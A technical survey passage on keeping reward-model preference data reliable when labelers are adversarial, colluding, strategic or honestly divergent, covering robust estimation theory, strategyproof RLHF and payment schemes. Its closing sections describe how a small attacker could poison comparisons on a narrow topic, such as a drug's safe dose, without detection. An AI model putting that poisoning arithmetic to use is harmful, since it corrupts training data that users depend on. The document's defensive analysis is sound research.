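Suppose 250 of 1,000 labelers are honest. The other 750 can split into three groups of 250, each of which picks a different false reward and answers exactly as honest labelers would if that reward were true. The developer then sees four equally large and equally consistent groups and, as in the two-worlds proof for an even split, cannot tell from the data which one is honest. A list that omits any of the four rewards might therefore omit the true one. In general, if a fraction α of labelers is honest, there can be about 1/α equally plausible groups, and the list must include a candidate reward for each.

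Adversaries can't make the list much longer than this. If they split into more than three separate groups, at least one has fewer than 250 members, and the developer can ignore any group too small to contain all the honest labelers. Groups can overlap, however, because the same answers may be consistent with several rewards. Chen and colleagues give a counting argument that allows for overlap when estimating the mean of Gaussian data. If the candidates are far enough apart, each must account for at least α/2 of the dataset that no other candidate accounts for. These portions can't add up to more than the whole dataset, so there are at most 2/α candidates, or eight when α is 25%.

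Even the best candidate on the list can be inaccurate. False data that looks very different from the honest data forms its own cluster, but similar-looking false data can shift the estimate. Charikar and colleagues prove that, when the honest fraction α is at most one half, the best candidate for a mean is within about σ/√α of the true value, ignoring logarithms and constants. Here σ is an upper limit on the spread of the honest data in every direction. The bound is 2σ if a quarter of the data is honest and 5σ if 4% is.

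### Finding the best items with an unreliable crowd

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, developed an early version of this approach for crowdsourcing. In their setting, n workers rate m items on a scale from 0 to 1, and a manager wants to find the best share β of the items. For example, a developer might want the best fifth of a large pool of chatbot responses. Only a share α of the workers is reliable. The rest may collude, and they know how the reliable workers behave. The algorithm works as follows:

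1. Assign about k random items to each worker and collect the ratings.
2. Estimate, for every worker, which items that worker would place in the top share β.
3. Have the manager rate about k₀ random items.
4. Score each worker's estimated top list by the manager's ratings of the items on it. Keep the αn lists with the highest scores and combine them into one selection.

Step 2 is difficult because workers rarely rate the same items. With 10,000 items and 20 ratings per worker, about 96% of pairs of workers have no item in common, so the algorithm can't group workers by comparing them two at a time. Instead, it looks for a pattern across all the ratings at once. A complete table would have a row for each worker and a column for each item, with a 1 if the item is in that worker's top share and a 0 otherwise. If reliable workers agree, their rows are identical and therefore form a large block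 of low rank, meaning that a few basic patterns are enough to build every row in the block.

The algorithm looks for a table M that assigns high values to items the workers rated highly, while keeping the rank low. If A_ij is worker i's rating of item j, or 0 if the worker didn't rate it, the algorithm solves

maximize Σ A_ij M_ij

subject to 0 ≤ M_ij ≤ 1, each row of M adding up to at most βm, and ‖M‖_* ≤ (2/(ατ)) √(αβnm)

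Here τ is the tolerated error, or how far the selected items' average quality may fall short of the true best. The nuclear norm ‖M‖_* replaces rank to make the problem practical to solve.

The nuclear norm limit lets workers who rated different items reinforce one another. Adversaries can affect the rows of reliable workers only through this limit, because the other constraints apply to each row separately. Adversaries can submit about 1/α copies of the reliable workers' pattern with the items shuffled, so the limit must be loose enough to allow all the copies. Steinhardt and colleagues loosen it by a further factor of 2/τ to keep the adversaries' influence small, but say they don't know whether this is necessary.

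The limit on each row blocks a different attack, in which a spammer gains influence by giving many high ratings. If only 10% of the items are good, an honest worker gives few high ratings. Without the limit, a spammer who gives the top rating to a random half of the items would have more influence than the honest worker.

A shuffled copy of the honest pattern is just as coherent as the original, so step 2 can't eliminate it. The manager's ratings can rule it out, because the items at the top of a shuffled list are no better than average.

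### What the guarantee assumes

Like the Dawid–Skene model, the proof assumes that reliable workers make independent errors. Adversarial ratings may depend on anything, including all earlier ratings.

Reliable workers must also roughly agree with the manager about which items are better. They can be harsher or more lenient, as long as an item that the manager considers much better also gets a higher expected rating from them. Formally, if r is the manager's true rating and a is a reliable worker's expected rating, then whenever r(j) ≥ r(j′),

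r(j) − r(j′) ≤ L × (a(j) − a(j′)) + τ₀

The constant L is large if the workers barely distinguish good items from bad ones, and τ₀ allows for small disagreements. Suppose every item is either good (1) or bad (0), and a reliable worker rates it correctly 60% of the time. Good items then have an expected rating of 0.6 and bad ones 0.4, so a true difference of 1 becomes a difference of 0.2 in expected ratings, and L is 5. The guaranteed error is (L + 1)τ + τ₀. If τ₀ is zero, this is three times as large at L = 5 as at L = 1.

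Finally, the manager must rate after the workers have finished, because adversaries who knew the manager's ratings in advance could match them on those items and lie about all the others. The guarantee also requires that the manager is honest and that nobody tampers with the ratings.

### How many ratings this takes

With as many workers as items, and before constants and logarithms, the theorem requires

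manager: k₀ ≈ 1/(βτ²)

each worker: k ≈ 1/(βα³τ⁴)

| Honest share α | High-quality share β | Tolerated error τ | Manager's ratings | Ratings per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 125 | 25,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 3.7 million |

Neither number grows with the number of workers. With ten times as many workers and items, the manager still gives 125 or 1,000 ratings. If there are more items than workers, each worker's load rises in proportion, since every item must be rated.

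The manager's task is realistic, but the workers would have to rate far too many items. At one rating per minute, 25,000 ratings take over 400 hours and 3.7 million take about 30 working years. A worker also can't rate more items than exist, so the formula's figure of 25,000 makes sense only if there are at least that many items. Halving τ multiplies the manager's work by 4 and each worker's by 16. If reliable workers recognize good items only 60% of the time, as in the example above, τ must be divided by three to keep the same accuracy as at L = 1. That requires 9 times as many ratings from the manager and 81 times as many from each worker.

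Steinhardt and colleagues show that the manager's figure is close to the minimum when α is no larger than β. They think the workers' figure can be lowered, perhaps to about log(1/α)/(min(α, β) × τ²), which would be roughly 90 ratings per worker in the first case and 1,200 in the second. But they base this only on a loose analogy with results about finding communities in networks, and leave it as an open question.

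### When each labeler answers only a few questions

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, studied how small the honest share can be if each labeler answers only r yes/no questions. In preference data, a question could be whether A is better than B, provided that it has a definite answer. If honest labelers are wrong with probability p, independently on each question, the developer can recover nearly all the answers when

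α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r

With ten questions each and no honest errors, the honest share only has to exceed 1 in 1,024.

The case of two questions shows why this works. Two yes/no questions have four possible pairs of answers. If 30% of labelers are honest and make no mistakes, the correct pair gets at least 30% of the responses. The other three pairs share at most 70%, so at least one of them gets less than 25%. The developer can rule out every pair that gets 25% or less without ruling out the correct one. Doing this for every two questions leaves only a few substantially different sets of answers to the whole questionnaire, and the developer can use the trusted set to find the one closest to the truth. If α is exactly 25%, adversaries can make all four pairs equally common, and the data then contain no information, so the threshold can't be improved.

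The size of the trusted set doesn't depend on the number of questions, but the set can't identify every answer. Two answer keys that differ on only a few questions can't be told apart unless a trusted judgment covers one of those questions. Meister and Valiant therefore allow a small fraction of the recovered answers to be wrong.

The low thresholds require enormous crowds. If each labeler answers r questions, every possible combination of r questions needs enough labelers to answer it, so the number of labelers grows roughly as n^r, where n is now the number of questions. For 1,000 questions, this means about a million labelers if each answers two, and about 10³⁰ if each answers ten. With two answers each, the honest share must exceed 25% if honest labelers are always right, and 44% if they are wrong a quarter of the time. At realistic error rates and crowd sizes, the required honest share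 is only modestly below a majority.

### Spending trusted judgments where the crowd is divided

A developer can use trusted judgments more efficiently by waiting to see where the crowd disagrees. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, do this for learning a yes/no classifier, such as one that decides whether a response is safe. A share α of the labelers is honest and errs on any question with probability at most η. The largest share of the crowd that can support a wrong answer is then

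1 − (1 − η)α

A wrong answer can come only from the adversaries and from honest labelers who make a mistake. If 20% of the crowd is honest and errs 1% of the time, at most 80.2% of the crowd can give the same wrong answer. Any answer given by more than 80.2% must therefore be right, even though most of the crowd is adversarial.

When agreement is below that level, the developer can ask the trusted expert and remove everyone who answered incorrectly. Each trusted judgment then removes at least 19.8% of the crowd. Adversaries can avoid removal by answering correctly, but then they do no harm. The developer can't target gold questions at disagreements in this way, because they are prepared before the developer sees how the crowd votes.

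Zeng and Shen prove that the number of trusted judgments needed doesn't grow with the dataset, and that the crowd needs to provide only a constant multiple of the labels a perfectly accurate crowd would. In another version of their method, labelers mostly judge which of two items is more likely to deserve a "yes", which greatly reduces the number of yes/no labels but not the total number of questions.

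The proofs require the honest labelers' error rate, η, to be below α/16, where α is the fraction of labelers who are honest. If 20% of labelers are honest, they must be wrong less than 1.25% of the time on any question. The Bradley–Terry model often predicts far more disagreement than this among honest labelers. The method also needs an expert who is always correct. Both conditions are plausible for factual questions with clear answers, but not for pairs of chatbot responses that are similar in quality.

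### Longer lists and smaller errors

Lists of about 1/α candidates have a limited accuracy. Earlier algorithms look for a group of data points that overlaps with the honest ones, but the overlap may be unrepresentative. If it contains only a quarter of the honest points, for instance, it could be the quarter with the highest values, whose average is 1.27 standard deviations above the true mean for Gaussian data. Chen and colleagues showed in November 2025 that a longer list can overcome this. Their result is for Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction. To guarantee a candidate within τ of the true mean, the list needs a length of about

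exp(log²(1/α)/τ²)

up to a constant factor in the exponent, and no algorithm can guarantee the same accuracy with a substantially shorter list.

The list grows quickly as τ falls. With α = 25% and that constant set to 1, it has about 2,200 candidates at τ = 0.5 and more than 10⁸³ at τ = 0.1. The number of trusted points grows much more slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the list's length. It is about log²(1/α)/τ⁴, which is 31 at τ = 0.5 and 19,000 at τ = 0.1.

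The untrusted data are most useful when the number of dimensions, d, is large, because relying on trusted data alone would then be too expensive. A developer who ignored the crowd would have to average about d/τ² trusted points. At τ = 0.1, that is a million points if d is 10,000, but only 10,000 if d is 100, which is fewer than the 19,000 needed with the crowd's help.

The algorithm isn't practical, however, because the amount of untrusted data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the list. Even a list of 2,200 would require more than 10⁹⁰⁰ data points. Chen and colleagues call the algorithm efficient because, for a fixed α and τ, the requirement grows only polynomially with d.

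### Trusted sets for language-model preferences

No published work appears to test these algorithms on language-model preference data. The usual datasets also have one label per comparison and relatively few comparisons from each labeler, which is far from what the theorems require. Two papers from 2026 use a small trusted set to help train reward models, but neither proves a guarantee against an adversarial majority.

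Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, start from feedback on single responses, such as likes and dislikes. They estimate two error rates for each response: μ, the chance that a true like appears as a dislike, and ν, the chance that a true dislike appears as a like. The noisy feedback alone can't reveal these rates, so the method adjusts them until the corrected feedback resembles the trusted feedback on similar responses. It replaces each observed answer, coded as 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike, with

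(answer − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If μ is 0.2 and ν is 0.1, a like becomes 1.29 and a dislike becomes −0.14. Responses that people truly like then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1, and those they truly dislike average 0. The method uses the same error rates to correct the training loss, so on average the reward model trains as if the feedback were clean.

Pan and colleagues report that this method beat others for correcting noisy labels. Their proof assumes that the estimated error rates are accurate and that μ + ν is below 1 for every response. If a share ε of labelers always reverses the honest answer, both rates equal ε, so their sum reaches 1 when ε reaches one half. The method corrects errors that vary from response to response, but its guarantee doesn't cover a crowd in which most people lie. Pan and colleagues suggest collecting the clean feedback through expert audits or repeated annotation.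 Only expert audits would work against an adversarial majority, because repeated annotation by the same crowd would produce the same false labels.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses trusted data to decide how much weight each comparison gets. The method trains a reward model, measures how a slightly higher weight on each comparison would have changed the model's error on the trusted set, then raises the weights that help and lowers those that hurt. The training data was 155,577 comparisons from users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbot responses, and the trusted set was 6,796 carefully checked preferences about science, mathematics and coding. Weighting reduced the loss on unseen preferences of the same kind by 15% compared with equal weights.

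Some of that gain may come from favoring comparisons on technical subjects rather than reducing the influence of bad labels. Driss and colleagues also had 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, and they report that learned weights reduce the influence of adversarial examples. But even if they added all 10,000, these would make up only 6% of the full dataset. That is a useful test against spam, but it doesn't show how the method would perform if most of the comparisons were adversarial.

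## Labelers who disagree honestly or report strategically

Most of the guarantees so far assume that honest labelers share one reward. Suppose instead that 1,000 people compare a brief and a thorough explanation of a blood test. For 850 of them, the brief explanation's reward is 0.5 higher, so each picks it 62% of the time. The other 150 have a chronic illness and need the details. For them, the thorough explanation's reward is 4 higher, so each picks it 98% of the time.

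The vote comes out at about 532 to 468 for the brief explanation. A developer who uses trimming to guard against 15% corruption removes the 150 least probable votes, all of them for the thorough explanation. The count becomes 532 to 318 and the fitted difference 0.51, almost exactly as if the developer had never asked the 150 patients. But averaged over all 1,000 people, the thorough explanation has the higher reward, by 0.15 × 4 − 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.175. (This average treats a point of reward as worth the same to everyone, which is a common assumption in work on social welfare.)

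Tracking labelers can make things worse for these patients. If the patients disagree with the majority on most pairs, TriTrust-PBRL will give them negative trust values and count their votes for thorough explanations as evidence for brief ones.

### Why labels alone can't separate a minority from an attack

In a second hypothetical world, the 150 patients don't exist. Instead, a competitor who wants the system to ramble runs 150 accounts that answer exactly as such patients would. As in the proof of the one-half limit, the developer's data look the same in both worlds.

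The right estimate, however, depends on who the 150 are. If they are patients, the average difference in reward is −0.175. If they are fake accounts, only the other 850 people count, and the difference is 0.5. Any aggregation rule produces the same estimates in both cases, so in one of them its expected error is at least half the gap between the two right answers, or about 0.34, however many labels the developer collects. In general, if a share ε of labelers differs from the rest by D, the gap is εD.

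The dilemma arises because the developer wants a sincere minority to count. A developer who wanted only the majority's reward wouldn't face it, because that reward is 0.5 in both worlds.

One response is to fit a separate reward to each group. The labels can show that two groups exist and what each one wants, and the developer can train a policy for each and let users choose. A developer who needs a single policy must still decide how much each group counts. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) discusses MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of whoever is worst off. This would protect the patients, but it would equally protect a group of fake accounts, however small.

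Information about the labelers can show whether they disagree honestly or report strategically when their labels alone can't. Suppose the developer verifies the identities of 50 people drawn at random from the system's future users. If 15% of users really need thorough explanations, the sample should contain about seven or eight of them, and the chance that it contains none is 0.03%. A panel of experts who all share the majority's taste would wrongly confirm that the patients who need thorough explanations are adversaries.

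The developer can also cap each person's influence instead of excluding anyone. Suppose each person pulls the estimate toward their own reward difference, with a strength equal to the distance between the two, up to a maximum of 2. The 150 then pull down with a total strength of 300. The estimate settles at 0.15, where the other 850 balance this by each pulling up with a strength of about 0.35. The error is 0.35 if the 150 are fake accounts and 0.32 if they are patients, close to the unavoidable 0.34. Excluding the 150 would give no error if they are fake accounts but an error of 0.675 if they are patients. With the cap, fake accounts also gain nothing by claiming a difference of 40 instead of 4.

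### The error floor from honest differences

Federated learning has the same problem, because participants train on different data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, point out that a server can't tell whether a participant with an unusual update is an attacker or has unusual data. They prove that, in the worst case, the squared gradient left at the end of training is at least of order

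εζ²

Here ε is the corrupted share of participants, and ζ² is the variance of the honest participants' average updates. The gradient measures how far the model is from the best model for the honest participants, where the gradient would be zero.

The gradient therefore has a floor of order ζ√ε, the same form as filtering's floor when the developer knows only a limit on the honest variance. Both floors exist because a small, distant group of honest participants can look like an attack. Ignoring constants, the remaining gradient is about 0.39ζ at ε = 15% and 0.1ζ at ε = 1%. If the variance comes from real differences between people, more labels from each person won't reduce it.

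Robust rules can also do harm when nobody is attacking. If slightly more than half of the participants submit +1 and the rest submit −1, the average is close to 0, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return either +1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, where some digits were much rarer than others and each participant held different ones. Averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the geometric median and 80.4% for the coordinate-wise median. The models trained with either median learned only the most common digits.

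An attacker can exploit this weakness by copying an honest participant. When a fifth of participants did this, with all digits equally common, the geometric median reached 78.9% accuracy and plain averaging reached 92.7%. No filter can distinguish the copies from the honest update, because they are identical.

Bucketing, which here means averaging the updates in random pairs, raised the geometric median's accuracy under this attack to 91.2%. The averages are more alike than the single updates, but one attacker can corrupt a whole pair. With 25 participants and 5 attackers, up to 5 of the 13 groups contain an attacker, so the corrupted share can rise from 20% to 38%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that bucketing reduces the differences only on average over random groupings. It may not reduce them at all in some rounds, which is when an attacker can do the most damage.

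The floor disappears if the corrupted share is small enough and a single model can fit every honest participant's data at once, as very large neural networks often can. In preference learning, this would help when the prompt includes the reason people differ, such as the user's mention of a chronic illness. But if two people give opposite answers to the same comparison, no single reward model can fit both answers, however large it is.

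### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Removing unreliable annotators can change the values inferred from the remaining labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations don't reflect a stable preference. They studied the datasets PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

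Some of the inconsistency was extreme. One PRISM annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms annotator rated one request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Across the PluriHarms pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

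The filter, which they applied to PluriHarms, uses a broader measure. For each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they divided the variance of an annotator's ratings within the theme by the variance of that annotator's ratings on random sets of prompts. They treated a high ratio as inconsistent. They then split the annotators at the median ratio and repeatedly drew panels of five. A panel labeled a prompt harmful if most of its members rated it above 50.

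Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority judgment on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, compared with panels drawn from everyone, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. Seventeen flips would be 18.6% of only about 91 prompts, and it isn't clear how to reconcile the two figures, so the percentage is best treated as approximate. The 11 flips also suggest that restricting the vote to either half changes some close results.

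Filtering out the less consistent half makes the combined judgment stricter, because the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable judgments tend to be permissive.

The measure may contribute to the result, however. It treats someone who rates every prompt about weapons between 80 and 90 as more consistent than someone who rates instructions for building a weapon at 90 and a question about medieval swords at 10, although the second person's view is coherent. The filter may therefore remove people who draw distinctions within a theme as well as people who answer carelessly. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

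### Honest errors that move together

Even sincere labelers who share values may make the same mistakes. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that distressing material, long hours and poor support could change what labelers prefer while they work. For example, strained labelers might favor responses that offer immediate emotional comfort. Because many labelers work for the same companies under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

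If a share f of the labels comes from people in this state, and the state raises their chance of preferring A by s, the overall share of votes for A becomes

p + fs

With f = 20% and s = 15 percentage points, a true 50% becomes 53%. An attacker who alters votes would have to change 3% of them to have the same effect. The shift doesn't average out as the developer collects more labels, even if each labeler's state is independent of the others'.

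The shift adds only 0.12 to A's fitted advantage in reward, but training can magnify the effect. Developers usually penalize the policy for moving away from the original model, and the weaker the penalty, the more a small difference in reward changes the policy. In the ideal case Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe, with a penalty strength of 0.1, the shift would multiply the odds of A over B by e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

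Correlation between labelers is a separate problem, because correlated labelers provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If labelers work in groups of n and the correlation within a group is ρ, the effective number of labelers is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For example, 1,000 labelers in groups of 200 with ρ = 0.1 provide about as much information as 48 independent labelers. The standard error on an evenly split vote rises from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2.

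This undermines methods that estimate reliability from agreement, such as the Dawid–Skene model, because they assume independent errors. If most of the crowd is in the shifted state, a labeler who isn't will look unreliable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, nobody has directly measured ρ among preference labelers, and the numbers above are only illustrative.

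### How exaggeration defeats averaging

Kleine Buening and colleagues study strategic labelers, who may misreport their preferences to get a policy they like better. Each labeler has their own reward, a weighted sum of known features, and misreports by answering as if the weights were different. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The developer aims to maximize welfare, the average of all the labelers' true rewards.

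Methods that maximize the average reported reward aren't strategyproof, and a single labeler can ruin them. Suppose ten labelers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and an eleventh cares only about humor, also with a weight of 1. Nobody cares how many semicolons a response contains. The policy can produce one of two responses:

| | Accuracy | Humor | Semicolons | True total reward | Total if the eleventh labeler lies |
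|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Response B | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |

If everyone is honest, A wins easily. The eleventh labeler slightly prefers B, so they answer every comparison as if semicolons had a weight of 10. B then appears to be worth 100 and wins, which gains the eleventh labeler 0.1 and loses the other ten a total of 99. Exaggerating about humor wouldn't have worked, because even a weight of 10 on humor would add only 1 to B's total.

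The trick works because the other labelers don't care about the feature, so their answers don't offset a false claim about it. It also requires the method to accept a weight of 10 from one person when the others have weights of 1. The paper's more general example shows that one strategic labeler can destroy almost all of the achievable welfare.

Protecting the worst-off labeler doesn't prevent manipulation either. Suppose response A is worth 0.5 to each of two labelers, while B is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. MaxMin-RLHF chooses A, because its lowest reward is higher. If the first labeler falsely reports A's value as 0, the method chooses B, and the first labeler gains 0.25.

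### Why full strategyproofness is so costly

When only two responses can win, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the response you like less can't help you. With three or more, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, someone who prefers A to B to C might rank B last to help A win. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if voters may have any preferences and at least three options can win, the only deterministic strategyproof rule is to let one fixed voter decide.

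Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem to show that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. The proof for deterministic methods works as follows:

1. Turn an election into a training problem by making each candidate a response. Give a labeler's favorite a reward of 1, their second choice a reward just below 1, and every other response a reward close to 0.
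2. Use the training method as a voting rule, so that the response it selects wins the election. If the method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule.
3. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the rule must either follow one fixed labeler or never select more than two of the responses.
4. If it follows one labeler, suppose that this labeler's favorite is nearly worthless to everyone else, and that their second choice is everyone else's favorite. The rule selects a response with a total reward of about 1, when another has a total of about k.
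5. If it can select only two responses, suppose that both are nearly worthless to everyone. The welfare is then close to 0.

Randomness doesn't avoid the limit. Gibbard later proved that a randomized strategyproof rule must be a lottery over rules of the two kinds in step 3. Suppose each labeler has a different favorite, but all share the same second choice. A randomly chosen labeler picks their own favorite, for a total of about 1, although the shared second choice would give about k. The rules limited to two responses don't help either, because when enough responses could be the shared second choice, those two will rarely include it.

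A developer who wants full strategyproofness for every possible set of preferences can guarantee at most 10% of the best possible welfare with ten labelers, and 0.1% with 1,000, however many comparisons each labeler makes. These limits come from worst cases built from extreme preferences. If all the labelers agree, letting any one of them decide gives the best result.

### A median that makes exaggeration pointless

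The theorem allows labelers to have any preferences over the available responses. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the theorem by restricting what the policy can do. They assume that it can set the average level of each feature independently. It could, for example, write longer responses without becoming more or less accurate or funny. The best policy for any reward then sets each feature separately, to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative.

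Taking the median weight for each feature makes lying pointless in this setting. If the median has the sign a labeler wants, they have no reason to lie. If it has the wrong sign, their honest report is already on the other side of zero, and exaggerating it doesn't change the median. In the semicolon example, ten labelers give semicolons a weight of 0, so the median stays at 0 whatever the eleventh reports.

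In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights from comparisons. The method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, does this in three steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeler's comparisons, and find the range of weights that are plausible for that labeler.
2. Find every median that could result from combining one plausible set of weights per labeler.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favorable of these medians.

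Estimation errors can affect the median, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. With n comparisons from each of k labelers and d features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that

gain from lying ≤ c₁ × √(d/n)

welfare lost ≤ √(d/k) + c₂ × k√(d/n)

Here c₁ and c₂ measure gaps in coverage. c₁ depends on how well the comparisons cover every possible policy, because a lie could steer training toward any of them, while c₂ depends only on coverage of the best policy.

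Suppose both coverage factors are 1, and there are 10 features, 100 labelers and 1,000 comparisons from each labeler. A labeler can gain at most 0.1 by lying, but the bound on lost welfare is 0.32 + 10, which is of little use if typical rewards are around 1. Reducing the second term to 0.32 would take a million comparisons per labeler. Adding labelers shrinks the first term but increases the second, because the proof adds up the estimation errors of all the labelers.

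The assumption of independent features is also restrictive. Thorough answers tend to be longer, for instance. Suppose length and thoroughness always rise together, and three labelers have these weights:

| | Length | Thoroughness |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Labeler 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Labeler 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Median | −1 | 0.5 |

The medians add up to −0.5, so the policy writes the shortest answers it can. Labeler 1 would prefer long ones, since thoroughness matters more to them than length. If they falsely report a weight of 1 on length, the median for length rises to 1 and the total rises to 1.5. The policy then writes the longest answers it can, so labeler 1 benefits from lying.

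The √(d/k) term needs another condition because it uses the median to estimate the average. This works if people's weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but not if a minority has much stronger preferences than the rest. In the blood test example, the median difference in reward is 0.5 and the average is −0.175, and the developer can't narrow that gap by asking more people. The median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, which protects it against exaggeration but also leaves out the patients' greater need.

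### Paying for truthful answers

A developer can use payments to change labelers' incentives without changing how it combines their answers, but the right payment depends on why the labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues consider labelers who guess to save effort. The developer checks some of their answers and pays a bonus based on the results.

Comparing a labeler's answers with an expert's can penalize honest disagreement. If the expert prefers A 75% of the time and a labeler prefers B 75% of the time, they agree on only 37.5% of answers. Someone who flips coins agrees with the expert half the time, and would earn more than the labeler if pay depended on agreement. Liu and colleagues propose checking labelers' answers for consistency with their own earlier ones. If the two answers are independent, the same labeler would agree with themselves 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the coin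 flipper, so their effort would be rewarded despite their unusual taste. Real labelers may remember their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than this.

The form of the bonus also matters. A binary contract pays a fixed bonus to anyone whose score passes a threshold, while a linear contract pays in proportion to the score. Liu and colleagues compare each with an ideal contract based on the labeler's true level of care. With n checked answers, the binary contract falls short by order 1/√(n log n) and the linear one by order 1/n, which is the best possible rate. At n = 100, these shortfalls are about 0.05 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

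Neither bonus deters someone who wants to influence the policy. A labeler who always claims to prefer semicolons is perfectly consistent and would collect the full payment.

For labelers who care about the outcome, other researchers have adapted the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss their report causes to everyone else. In the semicolon example, the eleventh labeler's lie causes the other ten a total loss of 99, so the eleventh labeler would have to pay 99 to gain 0.1. They would pay nothing for an honest report, so honesty is the better choice. The developer can then maximize average reward without the 1/k limit, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover rules that use money.

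This requires labelers to value money and reward on a common scale and to be able to pay. Advertisers who bid to influence a chatbot's answers might accept such charges, but people who label for a living probably wouldn't. Kleine Buening and colleagues for this reason avoid payments, which they describe as often impractical.

A developer can reward labelers with influence instead of money. In Hao and Duan's scheme, the developer collects feedback over many rounds and adjusts each labeler's weight according to how accurate they have been, so a labeler who lies has less influence in later rounds. This works only if the developer eventually learns which answers were accurate and labelers expect to stay long enough to care about their future influence.

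## Collusion, fake identities and attacks on a few prompts

A labeler who lies alone controls only their own answers. Corrupted labelers can do more harm if they coordinate, open extra accounts, or lie only on a few prompts. Some defenses account for these tactics, while others fail even against a small group.

### What collusion breaks

Worst-case guarantees already cover collusion. Datar and colleagues, for example, let one adversary control every corrupted voter, so their theorem covers coordinated attacks as long as fewer than half of the voters are corrupted. They also assume that a voter who sees the same pair twice gives the same answer, so a developer can't expose liars by asking again.

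Methods that infer reliability from agreement have no such protection. Suppose five honest labelers each answer 80% of questions correctly and make independent mistakes. Another person controls three accounts, flips a coin for each question and gives the same answer from all three. The Dawid–Skene model can explain these answers by treating the five as 80% accurate and the three accounts as guessing independently, or by treating the three accounts as always right and the five as guessing.

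The wrong explanation fits the data better because these three accounts always agree, while three independent guessers would all agree only a quarter of the time. If the three accounts are always right, the model gives the eight answers to each question a probability of 1/64. Under the other explanation, the probability is typically about 1/166. The ratio between these probabilities compounds with every question, so more data strengthens the case for the wrong explanation.

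A developer who accepts it will follow the coin flips and be right half the time. A majority vote of all eight accounts would be right 76% of the time, and a vote of only the five honest labelers would be right 94% of the time. Weighting labelers by reliability can therefore be worse than not weighting them, even when most labelers are honest.

Traganitis and Giannakis designed their check on agreement rates for this problem. When questions have two possible answers, the agreement rates of honest annotators follow at most four underlying patterns, so in principle five honest annotators can be enough to separate honest annotators from adversaries, however many adversaries there are. The developer still needs one trusted annotator or an honest majority to tell which group is honest. Adversaries who saw the honest answers could also avoid detection by copying them on most questions.

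### Attacks on a few prompts

An attacker who controls 1% of 100,000 comparisons can give 1,000 false answers. That is enough to overwrite all 40 comparisons about a drug's safe dose, or all 800 about a larger topic such as drug interactions.

He doesn't need that many. If honest labelers pick the better response 75% of the time, about 600 of the 800 answers are right, and altering 201 of them reverses the majority. That is 0.2% of the dataset, so his 1,000 answers are enough to reverse four topics of this size. In general, if an attacker can corrupt a share ε of all comparisons and a topic makes up a share m of them, the corrupted share within the topic can be as high as

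min(1, ε/m)

With ε = 1%, this is 2% for a topic that makes up half the data, 20% for one that makes up a twentieth, and 100% for the topic with 800 comparisons.

Many guarantees limit only the average error, so they permit an attack on one small topic. If the topic makes up 0.8% of comparisons, a method can get all of them wrong and everything else right, and still satisfy a guarantee of 1% average error. Ruling this out requires a guarantee for each topic, which requires enough honest data on each topic to outweigh the attacker. This requirement is similar to the coverage conditions of Mandal and colleagues.

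Ordinary testing would probably miss the attack too. If the reward model's accuracy on the topic falls from 75% to 25%, its overall accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.5 points for a test set the size of Wu's (8,552 comparisons). Testing each topic separately would reveal the problem if the developer has enough honest test labels for the targeted topic.

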